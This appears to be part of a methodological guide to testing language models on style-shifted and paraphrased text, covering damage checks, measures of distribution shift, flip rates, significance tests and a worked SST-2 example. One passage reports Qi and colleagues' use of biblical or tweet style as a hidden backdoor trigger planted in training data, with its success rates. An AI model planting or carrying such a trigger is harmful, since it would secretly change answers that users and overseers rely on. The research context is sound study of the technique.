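5. **Use a judge from another model family.** Ask yes-or-no questions about the label, and include the question as well as the answer. Run a second judge to see whether the result depends on the first.
6. **Have people check a random sample,** including items that the programs passed and items that they rejected.

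Chiang and Lee recommend testing the checkers on abnormal text. For a style test, this means planting errors in good rewrites, for example by deleting a "not" or swapping "buyer" and "seller", and counting how many each checker finds. The test should also include some undamaged rewrites in the strongest style, to show how many good items each checker would reject.

For the human sample, the tester should draw items at random from each style and each gold label, and mix in some unaltered ones. At least three people should label each item without seeing the original, the gold label or the model's answer, because knowing that the model had failed might make them look harder for a fault in the item. They should then see both versions and say whether the meaning changed. Comparing their answers on altered and unaltered items, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, separates damage caused by the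 alteration from ordinary disagreement between labelers.

If about 10% of items are damaged, a random sample of 200 measures the rate across the whole set to within roughly four percentage points, and a sample of about 385 measures it to within three. A tester who wants a separate rate for each style needs a separate sample from each. A second sample, taken only from the model's failures, shows how many of them are the model's errors rather than the result of damaged items.

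The damage rate also limits what the model's accuracy on the intact items can be. If A is the measured accuracy on all altered items and d is the share that is damaged, accuracy on the intact items lies between (A − d)/(1 − d) and A/(1 − d). With 86.5% measured accuracy and 10% damage, the range is 85% to 96%. The model's accuracy on the sampled items that people confirmed as intact gives a more precise estimate.

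Other researchers can judge such a check only if they know how the tester ran it. Of the 68 papers with human evaluations in Ostheimer and colleagues' review, 67 left out necessary details and only five released the ratings. Ostheimer and colleagues want researchers to report who the raters were, how many there were in total and per item, what they earned, how the items were selected, and the questions and rating scale. Releasing the individual ratings lets others apply a stricter or looser standard to the same items.

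## Measuring how far the text has moved

Testers need to measure how unusual the altered text is, because an item that is still ordinary English tests very little, even if its correct answer is unchanged. The text's distance from the base set is easy to measure, but its distance from the model's training data is harder to estimate, and many testers have not tried. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) point out in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that earlier robustness testers assumed a distribution shift instead of measuring it.

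### Word overlap and edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the original gives the character error rate. Changing "serious" to "serius" deletes one of seven letters, a rate of 14%. Word overlap is the share of words, or of short word sequences, that two texts have in common. The usual measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation.

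Both measures can show that the rewriter changed something, but they treat common and rare words alike. Changing "film" to "movie" takes five character edits and changing "does" to "doth" takes only two, even though "doth" is the unusual word. Shuffling a sentence doesn't change a plain count of shared words, because all the words are still there.

A free paraphrase in plain language also counts as a large change. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) had a language model reword prose explanations of Persian poems. The new versions scored only 2 out of 100 for overlap with the originals, but 0.906 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similar meaning. Their wording had changed greatly, but they were not necessarily unusual prose.

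### Perplexity

Perplexity comes closer to what a tester wants, because it depends on how probable a language model finds the text. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) )

Suppose a model gives each word of a four-word sentence a probability of 1/10. The perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. If an archaic word with a probability of 1/10,000 replaces one of them, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 56. In a 20-word sentence, the same replacement raises it only to 14. Testers should therefore compare each altered sentence with its own original, or with sentences of similar length.

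Garbled text can have higher perplexity than text in a rare style, so high perplexity alone doesn't show that a text's style is rare. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of several kinds of altered film reviews. Reviews in STRAP's biblical style had a perplexity of 161.8, compared with 441.2 for reviews with meaningless tokens such as "cf" inserted at random. The output of an older sentence generator, which rarely kept the original opinion, had a perplexity of 4,643.5.

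A second language model, trained on genuine text in the target style, can help separate a change of style from garbled text. A model trained on the Bible should assign good biblical English a higher probability than a general model does, while both should assign garbled text a low probability. The second model should not be the rewriter, which will tend to assign a high probability to its own output.

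Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. A text's perplexity under GPT-2 is a poor guide to how unusual the text is for a 2026 model, so the best choice is the model under test. If its developer withholds the token probabilities, a recent open model is a reasonable substitute, as long as the tester names it.

### Background and semantic shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) is the standard comparison of perplexity with its main alternative. It divides the features of a text into semantic features, which help to determine the label, and background features, which are independent of it. A change of style is a background shift, while a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is an example of a semantic shift.

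They tested two ways of detecting unfamiliar text. One was perplexity under a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the familiar text. The other was the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier, meaning the probability it gave to its preferred label. These are some of the results, as AUROC out of 100, where guessing scores 50:

| Familiar text | New text | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
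| SST-2 film reviews | IMDb film reviews | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |

Perplexity detected the background shifts, and confidence detected the semantic ones. A classifier that can still find the words of praise in a Yelp review should stay confident despite a background shift. That confidence was justified, since accuracy was 93.8% on SST-2, 92.0% on IMDb and 94.4% on Yelp. A shift can therefore be very easy to detect and barely reduce accuracy.

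Perplexity failed on smaller changes. It scored 43.9, slightly worse than guessing, when one word in a text was misspelled. It scored 19.6 when "and true is true" was added five times, because repetition makes text easier to predict.

These results come from small models, and perplexity seems to have become a weaker detector since then. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set of user prompts and measured their perplexity on prompts from other months, places and groups of users. The perplexity was close to that for randomly chosen prompts, even where other measures showed a large shift. They suspect the models were pretrained on so much text that little was unfamiliar to them.

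### Distance between embeddings

The measure that worked best for Seegmiller and Preum was MAUVE. It turns every text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and compares how often each of two sets of texts falls into each cluster. A score near 1 means that the sets are alike. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts and, importantly, also compared random samples with each other to get a baseline:

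| Prompts compared | Average MAUVE |
| --- | --- |
| Random samples | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later months | 0.54 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

The baseline is needed to tell whether 0.61 is a large shift. But embeddings capture topic and language as well as style, so the distance between places partly reflects differences other than style. For example, one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only English.

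Distance also predicted harm poorly across different kinds of shift. Models tuned on the wrong group of users lost 87% of comparisons with models tuned on the right group. Models tuned only on earlier months lost 44%, although the months were slightly further apart than the user groups, as measured by MAUVE. This may be partly because the competing models in the test of months had overlapping training data.

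Style tests have the opposite problem. A rewritten review has the same topic as its original, so an encoder that mainly represents meaning may give the two nearly the same embedding. Testers often use that similarity as evidence that the rewrite preserved the meaning, so they need a different measure to show that the style changed.

Researchers can also measure the shift using the vectors inside the tested model. Suresh and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's internal activity from a small number of features. Their energy score rises when the network rebuilds the activity poorly or needs features that are rarely active. For their small model trained only on simple stories, the average score was 527.9 on the training stories, 558.0 on fairly modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare. This order is plausible, and the researchers knew that the model had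 never seen either kind of poetry. However, the poetry differs from the stories in subject as well as style, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

### A classifier that tells altered text from original

A tester can also train a classifier on both kinds of text and see how well it separates new examples. Qi and colleagues did this with BERT, using SST-2 sentences and STRAP's rewrites of them:

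| Style | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Bible | 94.69% |
| Romantic poetry | 93.09% |
| Shakespeare | 92.64% |
| Song lyrics | 92.59% |
| Tweets | 78.43% |

The goal was to find a style that a model recognizes easily, so that an attacker could plant it in training data as a hidden trigger for a chosen answer. The trigger worked 94.7% of the time with biblical style and 72.3% of the time with tweet style.

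Both results support treating tweets as a milder shift than the Bible. BERT was wrong about one in five sentences for tweets and one in nineteen for the Bible. The other four styles are too close together to rank with confidence.

Classifier accuracy has a useful mathematical meaning. If there are equally many originals and rewrites, and a is the classifier's accuracy on new sentences, then

total variation distance ≥ 2a − 1

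Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. If Qi and colleagues' sets were balanced, the distance from the original reviews is at least 0.89 for the biblical versions and 0.57 for the tweets. These are lower bounds because a better classifier might distinguish the texts more accurately than BERT did.

The tweets may be milder partly because STRAP often failed to make its output look like tweets. A stronger rewriter could produce tweets as easy to recognize as biblical English. The strength of the change also varies within a style. One of Qi and colleagues' "biblical" sentences has nothing biblical about it: "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise". The name of a style is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the finished text.

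A classifier will use any difference it can find, including the rewriter's habits. To see how much those habits contribute, a tester can train another classifier to separate the originals from neutral rewrites. If its accuracy is 75%, then 78% for tweet-style rewrites mostly reflects the rewriting itself. Both sets should also use the same spacing and punctuation conventions, or the classifier may rely on SST-2's odd spaces.

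People miss many of the rewrites that a classifier catches, as they did with Doan and colleagues' persona rewrites. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 biblical rewrites with 160 original reviews and asked people which ones a machine had distorted. The participants' F1 score, which combines the share of rewrites they flagged with the share of flagged reviews that were rewrites, was only 15 out of 100. A reader can notice that a sentence sounds old-fashioned and still believe a person wrote it.

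Classifiers are also less useful for comparing large shifts, because their scores soon approach the maximum. Arora, Huang and He found that a simple classifier based on word counts scored at least 96.7 on all twelve of their background shifts. Those shifts changed the tested models' accuracy by between −22.6 and +6.9 points.

Within a single task, the distance can be more informative. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text and found that a detector trained on one language model's writing worked better on another's when a simple classifier had more trouble telling the two models' writing apart, with a correlation of 0.755.

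### Are Shakespeare and the Bible unfamiliar to a web-trained model?

All of these classifiers measure distance from particular datasets, so a style that is far from film reviews can still be common in the web text a model was trained on.

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh gave models one line from a Shakespeare sonnet and asked for the next. Over 350 pairs of lines, these were the shares that each model completed exactly or almost exactly:

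| Model | Lines completed |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0% |

Shakespeare was clearly in the training data of the first three models. The low scores are harder to interpret, because training a model to follow instructions may make it less likely to recite text it has seen. An earlier Gemma model completed 20.6% of the lines before that training and 4.6% after it, although the prompts also differed.

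*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) reports that an older model, GPT-4, had probably also memorized 41% of a selection of poems from two large poetry websites.

The Bible is at least as easy to find. *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible* (2017) took 33 English translations, including the King James Version, from a single public website. A model trained on such pages can learn what archaic words mean from verses that appear in both archaic and modern English.

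*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) lists an exact quotation from the King James Version of Deuteronomy among the passages that several models had memorized.

*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual training dataset drawn from the web, indicates roughly how much biblical text crawlers pick up. In 70% of its 1,868 combinations of language and script, Bible sites and Wikipedia supply more than half of the documents, and most of those are from the Bible. These are mainly languages with little other text online, so the figure is weaker evidence about English.

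Reciting a verse is still different from understanding a film review written in the same style, and such reviews are probably rare online. The evidence therefore supports calling these reviews unusual, but it does not show that biblical or Shakespearean English is itself OOD for a large web-trained model.

A tester could measure perplexity on both famous passages and obscure texts of the period, such as private letters. If only the famous passages are easy to predict, the model has probably memorized them. It has learned the style if it predicts the obscure letters nearly as well as modern ones.

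### Reporting the size of the shift

Readers can compare two tests only if the measurements come with reference points. Suppose a tester publishes these invented figures for a set of film reviews:

| Text | Words not in the original | Median perplexity | Classifier accuracy against originals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 0% | 60 | 50% |
| Neutral rewrites | 40% | 45 | 75% |
| Tweets | 45% | 55 | 79% |
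| Biblical versions | 60% | 110 | 95% |
| Originals in shuffled order | 0% | 900 | 99% |

For the first row, the classifier tries to separate two random halves of the originals, so it can only guess. The biblical versions differ from the originals more than the tweets do on every measure. The tweets are easier to predict than the originals, and the classifier can tell them apart mostly because they have been rewritten. The last row shows that text can have high perplexity without unusual words, so the tester should also demonstrate that the biblical versions are good biblical English.

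A tester should report more than one measure, because they can disagree about individual items. Suresh and colleagues compared their energy score with two older measures. The pairwise correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 on text with typos in 20% of the words, and from 0.37 to 0.66 with typos in 80% of the words.

Averages hide weak items like the sentence about the jab, so it helps to add the share of altered items that are more unusual than 95% of the originals. The tester should also give the sample size and name the language model and encoder used to compute each figure.

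Finally, testing each style at only one strength is not enough. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* notes that language models tolerate mild shifts fairly well but can get worse abruptly under severe ones. A tester who uses several replacement rates, or several values of p, is more likely to find where that happens.

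## Running the comparison and scoring it

A test's result depends on the wording of the items, the instructions, the decoding method, and how the tester scores the output.

### Keeping everything else the same

The instructions, any worked examples and the answer options should be identical for the original and altered versions of each item. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares a model's reasoning across languages, matches its instructions unusually carefully. As a control, it asks each English question again as an English paraphrase. The translated questions include an added instruction naming the language to answer in, so the paraphrases include an instruction to answer in English.

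The program that reads the answers must also work for both versions. A model may answer a review rewritten in biblical style with "Verily, the critic was well pleased", and a program that looks for the word "positive" will miss it. Testers should count refusals and answers the program can't read separately from wrong answers.

A model can also give different answers to the same text. Running the original items twice shows how often this happens. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and cites an earlier study in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If the original items produce a flip rate of 3%, a flip rate of 4% on altered items is little evidence that the alterations affected the model's answers.

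Most testers reduce this noise with greedy decoding, but that doesn't always remove it. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that identical inputs can still give different outputs because of hardware effects, and that users can't control GPT-5's randomness.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing a model's settings just to reduce noise. Greedy decoding is one such change. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 51% on the original review and 49% on the altered one. Greedy decoding turns this into one right and one wrong answer, although the probability fell by only two percentage points. It would also hide a fall from 95% to 60%, because the model would answer correctly both times.

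Miller prefers to score the probabilities directly. If they aren't available, he suggests asking each question several times at the normal setting and averaging the results. In his example, where some questions are much harder than others, getting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and getting four reduces it by half.

Testers should also keep the reasoning setting fixed and report it. Kaplan trained a model on advice and found that, as the harmful share rose, its answers got steadily worse with reasoning switched off but hardly changed with reasoning on until the share reached 90%.

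### The neutral rewrite as a control

As in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, a neutral rewrite splits the accuracy drop into two parts:

original − neutral = cost of rewriting

neutral − styled = cost of the style

Rewriting can raise accuracy by tidying the text, which hides part of the drop caused by the new style. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the originals, 92% on the neutral rewrites and 88% on the biblical versions. Rewriting raised accuracy by two points, and the biblical style then lowered it by four. Without the neutral rewrites as a control, the tester would report a drop of only two points.

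Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how misleading a test can be without this control. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, so the first result alone is not enough to establish gender bias.

They also repeated a study of medical triage that had altered the style of patients' descriptions. One alteration added uncertain phrases such as "I think", and another, the expressive style, added exclamations and words such as "really". Two more changed gender. Only five of the 120 comparisons with neutral paraphrases were statistically significant, all for the expressive style on the smaller of two Llama models. With just 100 descriptions, the study could easily have missed small effects.

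The control should change about as much of the text as the style rewrite does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a neutral paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. A biblical version replaces most of a sentence, so a neutral rewrite that changes three words is too weak a control. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* notes that a language model restates a question almost word for word by default, so the prompt may have to explicitly request larger changes.

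Running the originals twice can't replace the neutral rewrite. In the triage study, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeated answers, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

Neutral rewrites can be damaged too, which makes the drop in score from rewriting look larger and the drop from style look smaller. Both subtractions should therefore use only items that are intact in all three versions.

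### Accuracy drop, flips and disagreement

A single rewrite can't show whether a model has trouble with the style or just with one awkward sentence, so it is better to make several per item. The tester should fix the number in advance and keep every valid rewrite, whatever the model answers. Here is an invented test with four rewrites of each question:

| Question | Original wording | Rewrites answered correctly |
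| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Right | 4 of 4 |
| B | Right | 3 of 4 |
| C | Right | 1 of 4 |
| D | Wrong | 3 of 4 |
| E | Wrong | 0 of 4 |

The same answers give very different scores:

| Measure | Questions that count | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy drop (original minus average over rewrites) | All | 60% − 55% = 5 points |
| Lost (right, then wrong on most rewrites) | C | 20% |
| Gained (wrong, then right on most rewrites) | D | 20% |
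| Disagreement within the set of rewrites | B, C, D | 60% |
| Correct on all rewrites | A | 20% |
| Correct on at least one rewrite | A, B, C, D | 80% |

The flip rate counts both losses, where a right answer becomes wrong, and gains, where a wrong answer becomes right. With one rewrite per item, the accuracy drop is the share of items lost minus the share gained. With several rewrites, the tester can compare the original answer with the majority answer, as in the table. Majority accuracy there is 60%, the same as the original accuracy, so there is no drop by this measure. But a majority vote hides isolated errors. Question B, for example, counts as right, although a user who chose the fourth wording would get a wrong answer.

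Some researchers divide the losses by the number of items that were right originally, and the gains by the number that were wrong. In the example, this changes the loss rate from 20% to 33% and the gain rate from 20% to 50%. A published flip rate is hard to interpret if the denominator isn't given.

Reporting only the losses can make a model look sensitive to style when it is just unreliable. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any item correctly, regardless of wording. After rewriting, it will still miss 20% of the items it first answered correctly. Over the whole set, it loses 16% of items and gains another 16%.

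### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, make a strong case for scoring each item as well as the average. They paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, while GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems. They made and filtered the paraphrases in three stages:

1. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several versions of each question, with a hint each time to change the structure or adopt a tone such as formal or casual.
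2. A program discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the meaning was the same, and a separate model checked entailment in both directions. A version had to pass both checks.

People agreed with this process on 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, depending on the benchmark. Thirteen models, none of which is a leading model now, then answered every version with deterministic decoding. Four were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the rest were open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

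Average accuracy mostly moved by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But for up to 23% of questions, the majority result on the paraphrases differed from the result on the original. In the worst case, nearly half of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. Some examples:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrases | Original and majority differ | Sets with conflicts |
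| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

The third row shows how changes can cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B's majority accuracy on TruthfulQA was the same as its original accuracy, but the published rates imply that it lost 22 of the 385 questions and gained 22 others.

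Those 44 questions are 11% of the total. The 23% figure also counts changes between a wrong answer and no answer, because the factual benchmarks have three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted). On MATH-500, where an answer is either right or wrong, the 23% for Qwen-3 0.6B consists of changes in correctness, with 18 answers becoming wrong and 12 becoming right.

The three labels also show whether accuracy dropped because the model gave more wrong answers or because it declined to answer more often. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's correct answers fell from 9.1% to 7.1%, and its wrong answers also fell, from 36.5% to 27.8%. Paraphrasing mostly made the model decline more often, which many users would prefer to a wrong answer.

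Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent, but none was perfectly consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found, in separate tests, that on average models gave two or more different answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording changed.

Some of the instability probably came from damaged paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K paraphrases as well, the share of questions where the original and majority results differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama-3 8B, it barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. This fits the earlier point that damaged items make up a larger share of a good model's failures. The overall pattern held under the stricter check.

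Faghih and colleagues also use the gains to question a common explanation for accuracy drops, that models memorized the benchmark's wording. Memorization alone should make paraphrasing cause mostly losses, but models also got questions right that they had first got wrong, so it can't be the whole explanation. It could still cause part of a drop, especially where losses far outnumber gains.

### Asking the model to paraphrase first

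Many models answered at least one paraphrase correctly after failing on the original question, so Faghih and colleagues prompted models to write several paraphrases themselves, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give one answer. This increased the share of correct answers for six of seven models on a subset of SimpleQA.

It also made some models guess more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no change in wrong answers. GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

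The method might help with unfamiliar styles, since a model could restate a review written in biblical style in plain English before judging it. A tester should score that as a separate condition, because the result reflects the method as well as the model.

### Being correct on all rewrites gets harder with more rewrites

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each rewrite correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get all the rewrites right only 59% of the time when there are five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and 43% of the time when there are eight.

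In practice, the score usually falls more slowly, because some items are easy however they are worded and others are hard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when attempts have a common difficulty, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as the simple power rule predicts. In the extreme case, a model gets the same 90% of items right in every wording, so its score stays at 90% however many rewrites there are.

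*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports these figures for recent models that attempted the same auditing tasks up to eight times:

| Model | One attempt | All five correct | All eight correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 48% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 19% | 18% |

The power rule would give Claude Opus 5.5 only 16% for five attempts. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini succeeds on mostly the same tasks each time. The wording never changed in this test, so a low score for "correct on all" doesn't by itself show that a model is sensitive to wording. A tester can check for sensitivity by asking the original question as many times as there are rewrites and comparing the two scores.

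Sets of different sizes need a correction. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, gives a formula for this. If a model answers c of an item's n rewrites correctly, the probability that k rewrites chosen at random are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For an item with six of eight rewrites correct and k = 3, this is 20/56, or 36%. The tester then averages over all items, using the same k for each. Filtering makes this correction important. One of Faghih and colleagues' stricter filters reduced the average number of paraphrases per GSM8K question from 8.4 to 4.4, which would raise the "correct on all" score even if the model answered just as before.

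The "correct on at least one rewrite" score has the opposite bias, because it rises as the number of rewrites grows. Faghih and colleagues treat one correct answer as a sign that the model has the knowledge, arguing that lucky guesses are unlikely when answers are open-ended. That argument doesn't work for film reviews with two labels, where random guessing would get at least one of five rewrites right 97% of the time.

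### Testing whether a drop is more than chance

Suppose two tests on the 872 SST-2 sentences produce the same accuracy drop:

| | Losses | Gains | Accuracy drop | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test | 20 | 15 | 0.57 points | 0.50 |
| Second test | 5 | 0 | 0.57 points | 0.06 |

The usual test for such data is McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changed. If the new wording made the model neither better nor worse, each changed item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The p-value is the probability of getting a split at least as uneven as the observed one by chance. If five items change and all are losses, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, because five losses and five gains each have a probability of 1/32. A split of 20 to 15 would often occur by chance.

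The second test therefore gives stronger evidence of a real drop, although its p-value is still above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Six losses and no gains would give a p-value of 0.03. With so few losses, the tester should read every one, because two or three damaged items could account for much of the result.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses this exact calculation for fewer than 25 changed items and an approximation for larger numbers. With b losses and c gains, the approximation is

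χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For the first test this is 16/35, or 0.46, which again gives a p-value of 0.50. The same test can measure the effect of the style alone if the neutral rewrites replace the originals.

The method also works on published results. GPT-4.1's rates on TruthfulQA imply 18 losses and 13 gains when its original answers are compared with the majority. The p-value is about 0.47, so its majority accuracy may not have fallen, even though many individual answers changed.

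A high p-value doesn't show that a style is harmless. In the first test, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 1.9. Miller's formula for planning a test gives a rough guide to what a paired test can detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real drop, the drop has to be at least about

2.8 × √(f/n)

where n is the number of items and f is the share that change in either direction. With 872 sentences, this is 2.1 points if 5% of items change and 3.7 points if 15% do. A drop of one point on SST-2 is therefore hard to separate from chance unless very few answers change.

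Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it compares each item with its own altered version. In the first test, the standard error of the drop is 0.7 points. With two separate sets of 872 reviews and accuracy of about 93%, it would be 1.2 points. Readers can make only this weaker comparison when a paper reports just the two accuracies, so testers should release the result for every item.

Averaging repeated answers to each question lets a paired comparison detect smaller differences. Wang (2025) estimates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on a coding test with 164 questions, two models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

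Five rewrites of each of 872 reviews give 4,360 answers, but these answers aren't independent, because a review that is hard in one wording is often hard in the others. Kaplan, who uses six paraphrases per question, therefore treats the question as the independent unit. A tester can do the same by averaging each item's score over its rewrites and subtracting that average from the item's original score, which leaves one difference per item. Ignoring this grouping can make results look far too precise. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

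Testing many styles also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten styles have no effect and each gets an independent test at the 0.05 level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues divide the threshold by the number of tests in each group, so ten styles would require a p-value below 0.005.

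## A worked case with film reviews in Shakespearean, biblical and poetic English

In 2023, Wang and colleagues altered the 872 SST-2 sentences in ten ways and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each review was positive or negative. Two versions changed individual words, one by adding misspellings and the other by substituting Shakespearean words from the online translator LingoJam. For the other eight, they used STRAP to rewrite the sentences in four styles (tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and Romantic poetry), each at p = 0 and p = 0.6.

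The scores are now out of date, but other testers still use the sentences. The prompt that Wang and colleagues list for SST-2 allows only the answers "positive" and "negative", so a model has no way to report that a review expresses no clear opinion.

### The scores

These are the accuracies without any examples in the prompt, with the drop from the original sentences in points:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Drop | GPT-4 | Drop |
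| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 88.65% | | 94.38% | |
| Misspellings and spaces | 87.39% | 1.26 | 93.81% | 0.57 |
| Shakespearean words | 83.26% | 5.39 | 92.66% | 1.72 |
| Tweets, p = 0 | 82.00% | 6.65 | 90.37% | 4.01 |
| Tweets, p = 0.6 | 80.96% | 7.69 | 90.60% | 3.78 |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | 80.05% | 8.60 | 89.11% | 5.27 |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | 64.56% | 24.09 | 83.14% | 11.24 |
| Bible, p = 0 | 70.99% | 17.66 | 84.52% | 9.86 |
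| Bible, p = 0.6 | 63.07% | 25.58 | 83.14% | 11.24 |
| Romantic poetry, p = 0 | 68.58% | 20.07 | 86.01% | 8.37 |
| Romantic poetry, p = 0.6 | 69.27% | 19.38 | 85.78% | 8.60 |

Every figure corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 872, so Wang and colleagues evidently scored all the rewrites, damaged or not.

GPT-4's score fell 0.57 points on misspelled text because it classified five fewer sentences correctly, 818 instead of 823. Even if it got five sentences newly wrong and none newly right, the drop would fall just short of statistical significance. With the Shakespearean word list, GPT-4 classified 15 fewer sentences correctly. That drop is statistically significant only if no more than 51 of its answers changed, and the published totals don't show how many did. GPT-3.5 classified 47 fewer sentences correctly with the word list, a drop that is statistically significant however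 many answers changed.

The sentence-level versions lowered accuracy far more. On the biblical reviews at p = 0.6, errors roughly tripled for both models, from 49 to 147 for GPT-4 and from 99 to 322 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 lost two-thirds of its lead over guessing, which would score about 50%, while GPT-4 lost a quarter.

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is the more robust model, which fits the results on all ten versions. They also conclude that less common styles hurt performance more, but this depends on their assumption that tweets are more familiar to the models than the other styles. STRAP's tweets were also its weakest imitations, so they may have been easier because they changed the original reviews less.

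The figures that Krishna and colleagues published for STRAP support this suspicion, though they measured other text. Across the eight sentence-level versions, GPT-4's accuracy has a correlation of 0.94 with their scores for similarity of meaning and −0.82 with their scores for how recognizable the target style is. For GPT-3.5, the correlations are 0.90 and −0.87. Eight versions are too few to tell whether accuracy fell because the rewriting lost meaning or because the style was unfamiliar.

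The two Shakespearean versions have the same problem. Raising p from 0 to 0.6 lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than 15 points on the Shakespearean reviews but made almost no difference on tweets or poetry. In Krishna and colleagues' measurements, the same change also lost the most meaning and added the most style when the target style was Shakespeare.

### Reading the altered reviews

The review that calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women" shows how uneven the rewriting is. *aiXamine* prints all of its versions. This is what STRAP did to the words that carry the praise:

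| Version | The words that remain | Is it still praise? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweet, p = 0 | "a refreshingly serious look at young women" | Yes |
| Tweet, p = 0.6 | "a refreshing look at teenage girls" | Yes |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | "a most refreshingly serious look" | Yes, and stronger |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | "a soberly sad look on young women" | Unclear |
| Bible, p = 0 | "a refreshingly serious look at young women" | Yes |
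| Bible, p = 0.6 | "a refreshingly serious look at young women" | Yes |
| Romantic poetry, p = 0 | "the film's young ladies' view" | No opinion left |
| Romantic poetry, p = 0.6 | "the film's cheeky view of female life" | Unclear |

The greedy poetic version is an incomplete sentence. It opens with a concession that the film has humor and fanciful touches but stops before the main point, so a model that answers either "negative" or "positive" is guessing.

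"Soberly sad" fails because it loses "refreshingly", the word that made the original favorable, and adds nothing favorable in its place. A critic could still mean it as praise, since many good films are sad, but some readers would probably label it negative, which would be wrong according to the gold label.

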